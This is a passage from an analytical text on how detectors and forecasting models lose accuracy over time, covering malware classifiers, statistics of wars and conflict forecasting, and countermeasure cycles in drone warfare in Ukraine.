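Researchers have since compiled records longer than three years. *LAMDA* (2025) covers 2013 to 2025, except 2015, with over a million Android apps and 1,380 malware families. It also contains 150,000 samples that are each the only one of their family in the dataset, so a classifier can't learn from related samples in the training data. About 37% of the apps are malware, well above Pendlebury and colleagues' estimates for Android as a whole, so scores on the full set will tend to be better than in actual use.

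In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) cover the same years and describe each app by the contents of its files, its behaviour in a test environment and the structure of its code. They find that these three descriptions agree less as time passes. A defender who combines several detectors, hoping that one will make up for another's mistakes, therefore has to expect the combination to get worse over time too.

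*EMBER2024* (2025) provides more than 3.2 million files, in Windows and other formats, and a separate challenge set of malware. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the challenge set consists of 6,315 malicious files that at first got past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many such products. The detector released with the data catches 94.48% of malware in the ordinary test set while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files, but it does much worse on the challenge set. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since the challenge set contains only files that had already evaded other detectors. Still, a defender facing a capable attacker can probably learn more from results on the challenge set than from results on the ordinary test set.

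Detectors can also fail when little or no time has passed since training. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compares program behaviour recorded in sandboxes, which are isolated machines for running suspicious files, with behaviour recorded on ordinary users' computers. Classifiers trained on sandbox recordings detect about 95% of malware in sandboxes but only about 17% on users' computers, again with 1% false alarms. Help Net Security's *Malware detectors trained on one dataset often stumble on another* (2026) reports a similar problem with public collections of Windows malware. A detector may therefore do badly in its first month of service for reasons unrelated to the opponent.

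### How recent the data have to be

In one volume of *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) examined datasets for detecting network intrusions and malware. They found distribution shift in standard datasets for both tasks, though it was easier to detect in some than in others. They recommend two kinds of test.

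The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a single quantity, such as file size, in old and new data. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions. If 30% of the old files and 55% of the new ones are smaller than one megabyte, and the difference is no larger at any other size, the statistic is 0.25. The test needs no labels, so a defender can run it as soon as the data arrive, but without labels it cannot detect changes in which files are harmful. A large shift in file sizes also may not matter to a detector that ignores file size.

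The other is a segmentation test, which splits a dataset into parts, for instance by date, and measures how well a model trained on one part performs on another. Steier and colleagues would use the results to estimate how fast data lose their value, and from that the system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining. If detection falls by 2 percentage points a month and the organisation can tolerate a loss of 10, the shelf life is five months. This assumes that detection keeps falling at its past rate, but an opponent who has been saving a countermeasure can use it and make retraining necessary within a day.

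Steier and colleagues conclude that the recency of data matters as well as its quality, and that needing recent data limits how much is available and therefore how well the system can perform. For example, suppose a defender labels 100 malicious files a month to estimate what share have a certain feature. The true share is near 50% and rises by 1 percentage point a month. With only the latest month's files, the typical sampling error is 5 points. Using two years of files reduces it to 1 point, but the average file is a year old, so the estimate is about 12 points too low. The combined error is smallest with four months of files, when the sampling error is 2.5 points and the error from older data is 2 points, giving about 3.2 points in total (the square root of the sum of their squares).

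To halve the error to 1.6 points, the defender has to label 800 files a month instead of 100 and use only the last two months of files. Older files don't help, however many there are. If the share were constant, four times as many files would halve the error, and the defender could get them just by waiting.

### Ordinary change and deliberate evasion

Android changes every year, so new apps, harmful or not, use functions that did not exist when an older classifier was trained. People also take up new kinds of app and drop old ones, and malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Security researchers usually call all of these changes concept drift, but the remedies differ, as they did for the drone microphones.

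The split by date measures the two together. Pendlebury and colleagues trained their models on stored apps, years after the malware was written, so the people who wrote malware in 2015 and 2016 could not have been responding to those models. They may have been responding to the antivirus products of the time, or to published research. Strictly speaking, most of the fall in DREBIN's score is therefore not endogenous non-stationarity. A classifier in use might age faster, because malware writers would have a reason to study it.

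Experiments can separate the effects of ordinary and deliberate change, but only by simulating at least one of them. To imitate ordinary change, Dalvi and colleagues trained their filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of emails. The filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that second collection. The simulated spammer had got every message past the ordinary filter. Deliberate change did far more damage in these experiments, though few real spammers know a filter as well as the simulated one did.

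Ageing and attacks may also reinforce each other. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) tested Android malware detectors on later apps, using both the original data and data altered to mislead the detector. As the time between training and test grew, accuracy fell in both cases, and in some configurations the attacks also succeeded more often. If ordinary ageing makes a detector easier to fool, nobody can neatly divide its loss of accuracy between ageing and the opponent.

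Real evasive files, such as those in the EMBER2024 challenge set, don't settle the question either. A file may get past every product because its author worked to evade detection, or simply because it is new. To tell which, researchers would need to know what the author would have written if there had been no detectors. A large organisation could get closer to an answer by introducing a new detector on some of its networks first and comparing the attacks on those networks with the attacks on the rest. This would work only if attackers treated the two groups separately, and researchers can't run the comparison afterwards from an archive.

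Roque (2018), in *Prediction in Cyber Security*, calls it adversarial invalidation when a method loses its usefulness because the opponent has undermined or counteracted it. He describes how this can happen before a method enters service. One side develops an answer to a new technology that is hurting it, but the other side has meanwhile been working on the next generation, so the answer arrives too late to be of much use. If a team takes six months to build and approve a detector, and the opponent's countermeasure cycle is four months, a good test score at the start of those six months is a poor guide to how well the detector will work in service.

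Roque also notes that malware authors may change a program because they think someone has detected it, or as a precaution. Precautionary changes are deliberate but don't respond to any particular detector, which makes adversarial invalidation even harder to measure. He offers as consolation that attackers also have to make predictions, and face the same kinds of error and ignorance as defenders.

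### What it costs to keep up

Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much a defender's effort improves a classifier's performance. In active labelling (usually called active learning), experts label only the apps the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier then retrains on them. In abstention, the classifier quarantines apps for someone to inspect when its confidence is too low to classify them. The table shows the effort required over the two years of testing, along with AUT based on F₁.

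| Method | Apps to label | Apps in quarantine | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Label the least certain 1% each month | 709 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Label the least certain 10% | 7,189 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Label the least certain 25% | 17,989 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Label everything and retrain monthly | 71,988 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Abstain when confidence is low | 0 | 10,283 (DREBIN), 3,595 (MaMaDroid) | 0.72 | 0.28 |

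Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling every file from the two-year period would take 900 days, longer than the period itself. Labelling only the 1% that DREBIN is least certain about would take nine days and give it more than half of the improvement from full retraining. Labelling more than 25% makes almost no further difference.

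MaMaDroid also improved without any new labels. Raising the share of malware in its 2014 training data from 10% to 50% increased its AUT from 0.32 to 0.53. It missed 2,689 malicious apps instead of 5,689, but wrongly flagged 4,160 harmless ones instead of 274. So part of the apparent ageing came from the classifier flagging too few apps.

Even with full monthly retraining, DREBIN scores 0.82, below the 0.91 estimated in cross-validation. The extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even when retrained. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* finds that retraining on a growing dataset reduces the loss of robustness to attack but does not eliminate it.

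The figures in the table are probably too favourable for two reasons. First, antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, and the researchers used settled verdicts. A defender who retrains every month must use early verdicts or pay experts to label the apps. Second, the apps in an archive don't change in response to the retrained classifier, and the theory of retraining suggests that the strength of such a response determines whether retraining works.

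A defender can save some effort by retraining only when necessary. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a group of classifiers that detects when its performance may be declining and retrains itself without new labels from people. On data from blogs, it needed considerably fewer retrainings. But a filter that learns from its own classifications could also learn its mistakes, and an opponent might try to make this happen.

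Abstention raised DREBIN's AUT from 0.58 to 0.72, about as much as labelling 1% of the apps did, but it quarantined roughly one app in seven. Inspecting the quarantined apps at 80 a day would take about 129 days. MaMaDroid did slightly worse with abstention than without, even though it quarantined 3,595 apps. Abstention helps only if a classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and this tendency can weaken as the classifier ages.

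*When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks* trained intrusion detectors with one family of attacks left out, then tested them on that family. The detectors did badly on the family that was hardest to tell from normal traffic, rather than on the one least like the other attacks. When an attack looks normal, the detector labels it harmless with high confidence, so the case never reaches a human analyst. Recalibrating the detector's confidence helped, but this required labelled examples from the new conditions, which a defender doesn't have on the first day of a new attack.

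Quarantine also takes time. A suspicious app can wait a few days, but the crew of an air-defence gun has to decide about an approaching drone within seconds or minutes. If the system abstains too often, the crew has to make most of these decisions itself.

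## The statistical record of war and of conflict forecasting

The standard dataset of wars between states contains only 95 wars for the years from 1823 to 2003, whereas malware researchers can test a classifier on tens of thousands of dated files. With so few cases, researchers still disagree about whether wars as a whole come from a stable process. The process could be stable even if every war surprises the people who fight it, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires in a city without knowing whose house will burn.

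### Richardson's two patterns

The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson studied the wars of 1820 to 1945. New wars seemed to begin at random, with the same chance of a new war every year, as in a Poisson process. Their sizes seemed to follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size. Richardson's model is stationary because neither the yearly chance nor α changes over time.

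Clauset (2019) tested both patterns in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, using the Correlates of War data, which cover interstate wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The power law fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α at about 1.53. For any size above that threshold, wars at least ten times as large are about 30% as common as wars of at least that size. Wars in this range have no typical size, and the Second World War, with 16.6 million recorded battle deaths, fits the same pattern as wars a thousand times smaller.

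To check the fit, Clauset generated artificial datasets from the fitted model and measured how far each deviated from its own best-fitting curve. For war sizes, 78% of them deviated at least as much as the real data did, so the power law is quite plausible. For the gaps between wars, which average 1.91 years, the figure was 13%, so the data are also compatible with a constant yearly chance of war, though less clearly.

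### Whether the peace since 1945 could be chance

Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the deadliest quarter of wars. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years on average, and five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Many scholars call the later period the long peace and attribute it to alliances, trade and the spread of democracy.

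Clauset used a simulation to test whether the long peace after the Second World War needs an explanation at all. He kept the starting year of each of the 95 wars, gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical sizes, and repeated this many times. Of the simulated histories, 62% contained a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11% contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars in 27 years or less.

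The 62% is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch anywhere in the record. Someone who had a reason to single out the years after 1939 in advance would calculate the chance for those 64 years only. If large wars began at random at a constant average rate of 24 in 181 years, a given stretch of 64 years would contain five or fewer about 15% of the time. That is still well above the 5% threshold below which researchers conventionally reject chance as an explanation.

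Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, extended the simulations into the future to estimate how long the peace would have to last to pass that test. If large wars continued to occur once every 12.8 years, the pattern would become statistically significant only after another 100 to 140 years. Even with no large wars after 2003, it would become significant only a few decades sooner. Clauset told Nautilus that a richer model, with information about where wars took place, who fought them and why, might shorten that time. The data stop before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has caused far more than 26,625 battle deaths.

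The test would need another century of data to detect a change, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that nothing changed. Suppose large wars arrived once every 6.2 years on average until 1939, and the rate then halved. Even an analyst who knew the old rate exactly would need to see four or fewer large wars in 64 years to reject an unchanged rate at the 5% level. At the halved rate, that would happen only about 41% of the time. Clauset acknowledges that he cannot rule out a change, but argues that it cannot have been dramatic.

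If the process is stable, the chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any 100 years is 43%, according to Clauset's model.

He has no explanation for this stability, given how much populations, states, trade and weapons have changed since 1823. He suggests that trends in different regions may have cancelled out, as Europe became more peaceful while wars became more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Stability at this level would be of little help to a system that recognises vehicles or drones, because the number of wars per decade can stay the same while the weapons change from muskets to machine guns to drones.

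### Long records and unreliable averages

A stable process can still be very hard to learn from. Suppose war kills 1,000 people in most years, but each year has a one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills ten million. The years are independent and the probabilities never change, so the process is stationary. It is also ergodic, because the average over a long enough history approaches the expected value of about 11,000 deaths a year. But a 100-year record has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe, and its average is then 1,000, one-eleventh of the expected value. If the record contains one catastrophe, the average is about 101,000, roughly nine times the expected value, and each further catastrophe raises it more.

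If war sizes follow a power law, a longer record may improve an estimate of their mean very slowly or not at all. If the share of wars larger than x falls in proportion to x^(−1.1), the mean exists, but halving the typical error of an estimate of it takes about 2,000 times as much data instead of the usual four times. If the share falls as x^(−1) or more slowly, the mean is infinite, and the average size of recorded wars tends to keep growing as the record gets longer. In Clauset's fit, the share falls as x^(−0.53), which implies an infinite mean.

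Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found a similar tail in a much longer record. They collected 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years with more than 3,000 deaths each, counting civilians as well as soldiers. Among the 331 that killed more than 25,000 people, the share larger than x falls roughly as x^(−0.67), which again implies an infinite mean. But no war can kill more people than there are, so the true mean has to be finite. To estimate it, they transformed each death toll Y by

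φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Here L is the smallest toll under study and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion in 2015. The formula hardly changes ordinary tolls but stretches those close to H towards infinity. Cirillo and Taleb could then fit a standard curve for unbounded data, reverse the transformation and calculate the mean.

They call the result the shadow mean. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the recorded average is 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. At other thresholds, the shadow mean is 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average.

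Cirillo and Taleb's data are rough. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China supposedly killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. The estimated shape of the tail is fairly robust to such errors. When they repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, more than 99% of the trials still implied an infinite mean before the correction. The shadow mean is less certain, because much of it comes from wars larger than any so far. The worst conflict in their data killed about 19% of the world's population, and nobody can check whether the curve holds beyond that.

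Their argument about waiting times does not depend on such extrapolation. Conflicts with more than five million deaths began 93 years apart on average. At a constant rate, the chance of 60 years without one is about 52%, so a gap that long is very weak evidence that such conflicts have become rarer. In the survey *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo recommends extreme value theory, the statistics of rare and very large events, for cautious estimates of this risk.

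### When the pattern might have changed

Other researchers have looked for a change directly, using change-point analysis. They take each candidate year in turn, fit one distribution to the wars before it and another to the wars after it, and pick the year for which the pair fits best. Two distributions always fit at least as well as one, so they also have to test whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

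Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, applied a method of this kind to 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007. They concluded that the series is less stationary than earlier work had suggested, and that the most likely change came in 1950, after which wars were less deadly. They modelled wars of all sizes rather than concentrating on the largest, as some studies do. This uses more of the data and so can detect smaller changes, but a change that shows up partly among medium-sized wars is less informative about the chance of another world war.

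The date is uncertain. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort pointed to 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Hjort told Apollon, a University of Oslo magazine, that the change could also have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War. *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2020) found changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century, and the University of York reported that the analysis also detected an improvement over the past 30 years.

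The political scientist Bear Braumoeller analysed the frequency of conflict separately from its deadliness in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He found no general decline over two centuries in how readily states used force against each other, apart from a drop after the Cold War. When he fitted power laws to the sizes of wars before and after the Second World War, he could not reject the hypothesis that the two slopes were the same.

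The result also depends on whether researchers divide battle deaths by world population. Spagat and van Weezel did so in *On the decline of war* to measure the risk to a randomly chosen person. According to Fagan and colleagues, they rejected the hypothesis of no change after 1945 or 1950 for some definitions of a large war. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. His objection applies to research on how wars arise, but estimating a person's chance of dying in one still requires dividing by population.

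Dividing the number of wars by the number of pairs of states that could fight has a stronger effect. Fifty states make 1,225 pairs and 200 states make 19,900, so a constant number of wars would look like a sixteenfold decline.

Anyone who trains a model on past wars has to choose between these views. Using all the wars since 1823 assumes that nothing important has changed, while using only those since 1950 allows for a change but leaves even fewer cases, and hardly any large ones. The defender who had to choose between two months and two years of malware files faced the same trade-off, but could always label more files.

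### Predicting the next few months

Most practical forecasts concern the next few months in a particular country, for which there are far more data. The Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a project of Uppsala University and PRIO, publishes forecasts every month of deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead, for countries and for squares about 55 kilometres wide. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), which compiles records of individual violent events, forecasts the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each country and province up to six months ahead.

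These systems are more accurate because violence tends to persist. A country at war this month will probably be at war next month, so a forecaster can do well by predicting no change. Suppose that 30 of 190 countries are at war at the start of a year and 27 of them are still at war a year later, while two of the 160 peaceful countries have gone to war. Predicting no change would be right for 185 countries, or 97%, but would miss both new wars and all three endings.

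In 2020 the VIEWS team organised a competition to predict how much the number of deaths from violence in Africa would rise or fall. One of the scores penalised teams for predicting a change in the wrong direction. The forecast period, October 2020 to March 2021, included the outbreak of war in the Ethiopian region of Tigray, which a forecast of no change necessarily missed. Forecasts of no change are still hard to beat on average error, because in most places the number of deaths stays the same in most months.

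For its 2023/24 prediction challenge, VIEWS asked teams for a probability distribution over the number of deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025. A distribution suits heavy-tailed data better than a single number does. A forecast of 100 deaths could mean that about 100 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 1% chance of a massacre of 10,000, and a government would prepare differently for each.

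New wars are hardest to predict in countries that have been at peace for many years. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, takes its name from this problem. Recent violence is a good predictor of further fighting, but these countries have had none, so Mueller and Rauh looked for warning signs in the topics of more than four million newspaper articles.

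Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms, because new wars are rare. Suppose 2 of 160 peaceful countries are about to go to war, and a system flags both but also flags 10% of the other 158. About 16 of its 18 alarms are false. The system may still be worthwhile if prevention costs much less than war. But when a government prevents a war, the correct alarm looks false in the record, and the system will be trained on that record.

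### AI forecasters and opponents who can respond

AI has improved quickly at general forecasting. In February, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting tournaments, reported that humans were still ahead. It projected that AI systems could overtake its community of users by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on a changing set of questions. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

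These systems use large language models that read the news and reason about each question. Some combine models from several companies and have them debate the answer. Developers can also test a system on a past event by giving it only the information available beforehand, then adjust its instructions based on what it predicted.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen, attributes much of the advantage to speed. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and followed Vatican newsletters about the Pope's travels for another. It can also look up how often similar events have happened, which helps most when the past is a good guide. *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and does not treat them as proof that AI equals the best humans.

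Most of the questions described in published accounts of the Cup did not involve an opponent who could respond to the forecast, though the accounts do not give the number that did. An election board, for example, does not change its results to defeat a forecaster. Other questions put to AI systems do involve opponents, such as one on the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, mentioned in the Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. But governments in a dispute over a strait respond to each other and have little reason to respond to a probability in a tournament.

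Betting comes closer to a contest, because other traders can learn from a person's bets and move the price against him. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. The profit is evidence of skill against people who adapt, but it was also the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many traders always include some luck. Most traders can also affect only the price, not the event they are betting on.

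An enemy can change the event being forecast, as the raiders did by switching roads. In the winter of 2021–22 the US government publicised its intelligence that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, partly to deter an invasion. Russia invaded anyway, but if the warnings had worked, the forecast would have looked wrong.

A commander therefore needs conditional forecasts, such as where the enemy will attack if the army moves its reserves north. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. AI systems have improved so much in the past year that the old result may no longer hold, and a new test is under way. Even a good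 conditional forecaster would have to judge what an enemy will do in a situation that has not yet arisen.

### Wars that repeat and wars that accumulate

A forecaster can go wrong in war even when the enemy does not adapt, by treating each month as another draw from the same distribution. Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, argues that the standard models of learning in war make this mistake by treating war as a repeated process, like a slot machine with fixed odds. In these models, a general who keeps failing should conclude that the enemy is strong, just as a gambler who keeps losing should conclude that the machine has poor odds.

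Suppose the enemy is equally likely to be weak, with a 50% chance of collapse each month, or strong, with a 10% chance. A weak enemy lasts two months on average and a strong one ten, so the general should at first expect the war to last six more months. After four months without a collapse, the general has good reason to be more pessimistic, because the probability that the enemy is strong has risen from 50% to 91% and the expected remaining time has risen from six months to 9.3.

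Friedman thinks that many wars are cumulative instead. Each month of fighting uses up men, money and patience, and the enemy gives in once the total passes some limit. If that limit is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and 12 months, the war should again last six months on average. But after four months without a collapse, the limit must lie between four and 12 months, so the expected remaining time is four months. After eight months it is two, so the same run of failures now makes a rational general more optimistic.

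In general, if p(t) is the probability density of the enemy's limit, the expected remaining cost after N rounds of fighting is

ERC(N) = [∫ t p(t) dt] / [∫ p(t) dt] − N

with both integrals running from N to infinity. Friedman shows that this falls steadily if the limit follows a normal distribution and stays constant if it follows an exponential one. It can rise only if the distribution has a heavier tail than the exponential.

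Cirillo and Taleb calculated the same quantity for death tolls, calling it mean excess, and found that it rises steeply as the toll grows. In their data, scaled to today's population, conflicts that passed 50,000 deaths went on to kill about 13 million more people on average, and those that passed one million went on to kill about 38 million more. Friedman found that the expected remaining duration of interstate wars falls almost continuously as they go on, while the pattern is mixed for civil and other wars. So the same kind of calculation can justify optimism or pessimism, depending on whether one counts years or deaths and which wars one includes.

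Friedman developed the argument from American decisions in Vietnam. US commanders hoped to reach a crossover point, at which the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, would lose more fighters than they could replace. Nobody expected to reach it in the first months, so failing to reach it then taught the commanders little about how far away it was. In November 1966 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wrote that it was impossible to predict when they would reach it.

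A learning system in his position would have had the same difficulty. The data from a thousand days without a collapse look the same whether the enemy will give in on day 1,001 or never. It would do better if it could measure what was running out, such as recruits or ammunition, but McNamara warned that all the estimates of enemy strength were very uncertain.

Success can mislead in the same way. In August 1914 the German army won at Charleroi and Mons as it advanced on Paris. A model of repeated battles would have given it a higher chance of winning the next one. But the advance was stretching its supply lines and exhausting its troops. The French also had more reason to fight hard as the enemy approached their capital, and the Germans lost at the Marne.

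The argument is uncomfortable because a government can always claim that victory is near. In Vietnam, the crossover that American officials were waiting for never brought victory. Friedman claims only that failure so far does not by itself show that persistence is wrong. Some processes in war are also not cumulative. He suggests that tips about the location of enemy fighters may produce results at a fairly constant rate, and the number of drones in a nightly attack may also be regular enough for next-day forecasts.

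Where the process is cumulative, the forecast depends heavily on the initial assumption about the enemy's limit, and past wars are the obvious source for that assumption. In the dataset that Friedman uses, of 286 insurgencies between 1808 and 2005, about 13% collapsed in their first year and 15% in their second, and the share fell each year after that. But these wars took place in very different circumstances, and a planner has to decide which of them resemble the present one. American planners preparing for the occupation of Iraq looked to Germany, Japan and South Korea, where occupying forces had faced little organised resistance.

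## Field reports from current wars

Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine, which began in 2022, produces more events in an hour than the few hundred insurgencies a planner could compare. In *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, three French senators, Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026), give an estimate that Ukrainian forces alone use up to 15,000 drones a day. A learning system there has plenty of data, but both armies keep changing their drones and their defences against them, so much of the data is out of date. The data's usefulness depends largely on the countermeasure cycle, the time from the first use of a weapon or system to the opponent's effective response.

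### One answer after another

Ukrainian forces developed a system that detects Russian drones by their sound, so that crews with heavy machine guns can shoot them down. The Russians responded by flying the drones about 400 metres higher, out of the guns' range. Janis Kazocins, a former national security adviser to Latvia's president, described this exchange in The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026).

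In Kazocins's account, the gun failed because its bullets could not reach the higher-flying drones. The microphones may still have recognised most of the drones, although a drone sounds fainter from higher up. A developer who checked only the recogniser's accuracy might therefore have found little wrong, and retraining it would not have increased the gun's range. Kazocins does not say when the drones began flying higher, and he gives no figures for how many got through before and after the change.

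Figures exist for an older case, the Excalibur, an American artillery shell that steers by satellite navigation. Jammers can drown out the faint satellite signals it relies on. Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) reproduces part of a statement to the US Congress by Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. According to Patt, the shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6% of the time six weeks later, once the Russians had adapted their jamming. That drop raises the average number of shells needed per hit from 1.4 to about 17. Patt's statement dates from March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how either side's equipment performs now. The Excalibur contains no learned model, but its drop in accuracy shows how fast an opponent can defeat a fixed design, and the same risk applies to a trained model that nobody updates.

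Drone pilots had a similar problem, because jammers also block the radio link between pilot and drone. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* describes several responses, based on interviews with 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers. In 2023 most small attack drones used two frequency bands, at 868 and 915 megahertz. By 2025 they were spread over a range from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, which was too wide for the jammers along the front to cover completely. Newer radio links also hop between frequencies. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable and need no radio, and others have software that takes over for the last part of the flight.

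These answers remained in use alongside one another. One of the people Molloy interviewed said ordinary radio-controlled drones were still relevant, on different frequencies. A jammer therefore faces a mixture of old and new drones, and a model trained on last year's signals will still recognise some of them. The model's overall hit rate may fall slowly even while it misses every drone of the newest kind.

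Image recognition also helps drones navigate despite jamming. In June 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry explained how it works in drones that fly more than 50 kilometres behind the front (Konyk, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). A neural network on board compares the camera's view with stored satellite pictures and works out the drone's position from landmarks. Snow or shelling can make the stored pictures out of date. But the Russians cannot jam the camera's view of a landmark such as a river, which, like the malware links that spammers had to keep, is a feature the opponent cannot easily change.

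The network also looks for targets, and the opponent has more ways to counter this. One is to deploy wooden or inflatable launchers, which are much cheaper than real ones. According to the ministry, the network can tell decoys from real equipment by comparing geometry, surfaces and engine heat. Konyk reports no error rates. An obvious next step for the opponent is to put heaters in the decoys to imitate engine heat.

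The Russians could also defeat the network by using more decoys of the same quality. Suppose it accepts 90% of real launchers as targets and mistakenly accepts 20% of decoys. If there are as many decoys as launchers, 82% of the objects it accepts are real. If there are five decoys for every launcher, only 47% are. The network's error rates are the same in both cases, so a test on the old mixture would not have revealed the drop.

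How far drones can do this alone is uncertain. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* said that drones with machine vision still relied on people to distinguish targets. The ministry's description is a year newer, and the technology has improved since, but the ministry has reasons to describe its drones favorably.

### Where the six weeks come from

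In October 2026 The Canadian Press reported that opposing forces in Ukraine take an average of six weeks to develop a countermeasure to new technology. It attributed the figure to a recent analysis by a French parliamentary committee.

That analysis is the report by Le Gleut and colleagues for the Senate's committee on foreign affairs and defence, dated 7 July 2026. Its summary gives an average of six weeks between the appearance of a new technology and the opponent's response. The main text, however, attributes the figure to the French armed forces staff, gives it as "of the order of" six weeks, and applies it to the time before an innovation either spreads or meets a countermeasure. An average over these two different events is hard to interpret. The short version, *La guerre des drones* (2026), gives the six-week figure in a box without naming a source.

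The figure is also older than the report. On 12 November 2025 General Marc Le Bouil, who commands French air defence, told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the average delay was around six weeks (*Compte rendu n° 17*, 2025). He gave two examples of adaptation. Drones guided by fibre-optic cable were a response to jamming, and the Russians fitted rear-facing cameras to their Shahed long-range attack drones after the Ukrainians began to chase them with interceptors. He did not say how long either response took or which cases the average covers. The October 2026 figure is therefore a French military estimate at least eleven months old, with no published data behind it.

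Other estimates differ widely. In C-UAS Hub's *EU Defence Minister Warns Europe Will Need Millions of Drones*, a vice-president of the drone maker Stark puts development cycles at two or three weeks, though his company profits if armies believe they must keep buying new models. A European Parliament report puts Ukrainian innovation cycles at three to six months, according to Theatrum Belli's *Drones épine dorsale des guerres contemporaines*. Patt wrote that a new weapon is at its most effective for only about two weeks. These estimates probably measure different things. A software update can take days, a new type of drone takes months, and a weapon can pass its peak long before anyone can fully counter it.

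An opponent can take longer to copy a new technology than to counter it. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the Russians began to use machine vision with the Lancet-3 drone in mid to late 2023, and the Ukrainians demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. The gap was between three and nine months.

Any such average also tends to leave out weapons that the enemy has not yet countered. If nine systems each last six weeks and a tenth is still working after two years, the average over the countered systems is six weeks, while the average over all ten is already nearly 16 weeks and still rising. Fibre-optic drones may be an example, at least as far as jamming is concerned. For a developer, six weeks is a reasonable guess at how long an ordinary improvement lasts, but it is not a constant.

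### Working time and repair time

The length of the cycle matters less by itself than in comparison with the time a repair takes. As an illustration, suppose that a system works perfectly for six weeks, that the enemy then defeats it completely, and that its developers need w weeks to produce a version that works for another six. Over many cycles it works for a share of the time equal to

6 / (6 + w)

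If the repair takes two weeks, the system works 75% of the time. If it takes six weeks, the system works 50% of the time. If it takes 26 weeks, as it easily can when an army has to sign a new contract and repeat its tests, the system works 19% of the time.

The model is crude, because the Excalibur still hit its target 6% of the time and many weapons lose their effect gradually. Developers can also start on the next version before the enemy has defeated the current one. If they start on the day the current version enters service, the system has no downtime when a repair takes up to six weeks, and it works 23% of the time instead of 19% when a repair takes 26 weeks. But they then have to guess how the enemy will respond.

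The share of time that a system works is also an average over time, and an enemy can choose when to attack. A system that works 75% of the time won't help the defenders if the offensive comes in the two weeks when it doesn't work. The Russians would know when those weeks begin, because they begin when the Russians deploy a countermeasure.

Kazocins warns NATO members against buying large numbers of Ukraine's best current drones and storing them for a possible Russian attack, since what works today may no longer work in six or eight weeks. He would rather they buy a service that keeps developing. The Canadian Press also spoke to DK Unity, a maker of interceptor drones, which says it gets weekly information from the front through a partner company that works with more than 100 Ukrainian units.

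### Footage as a stockpile

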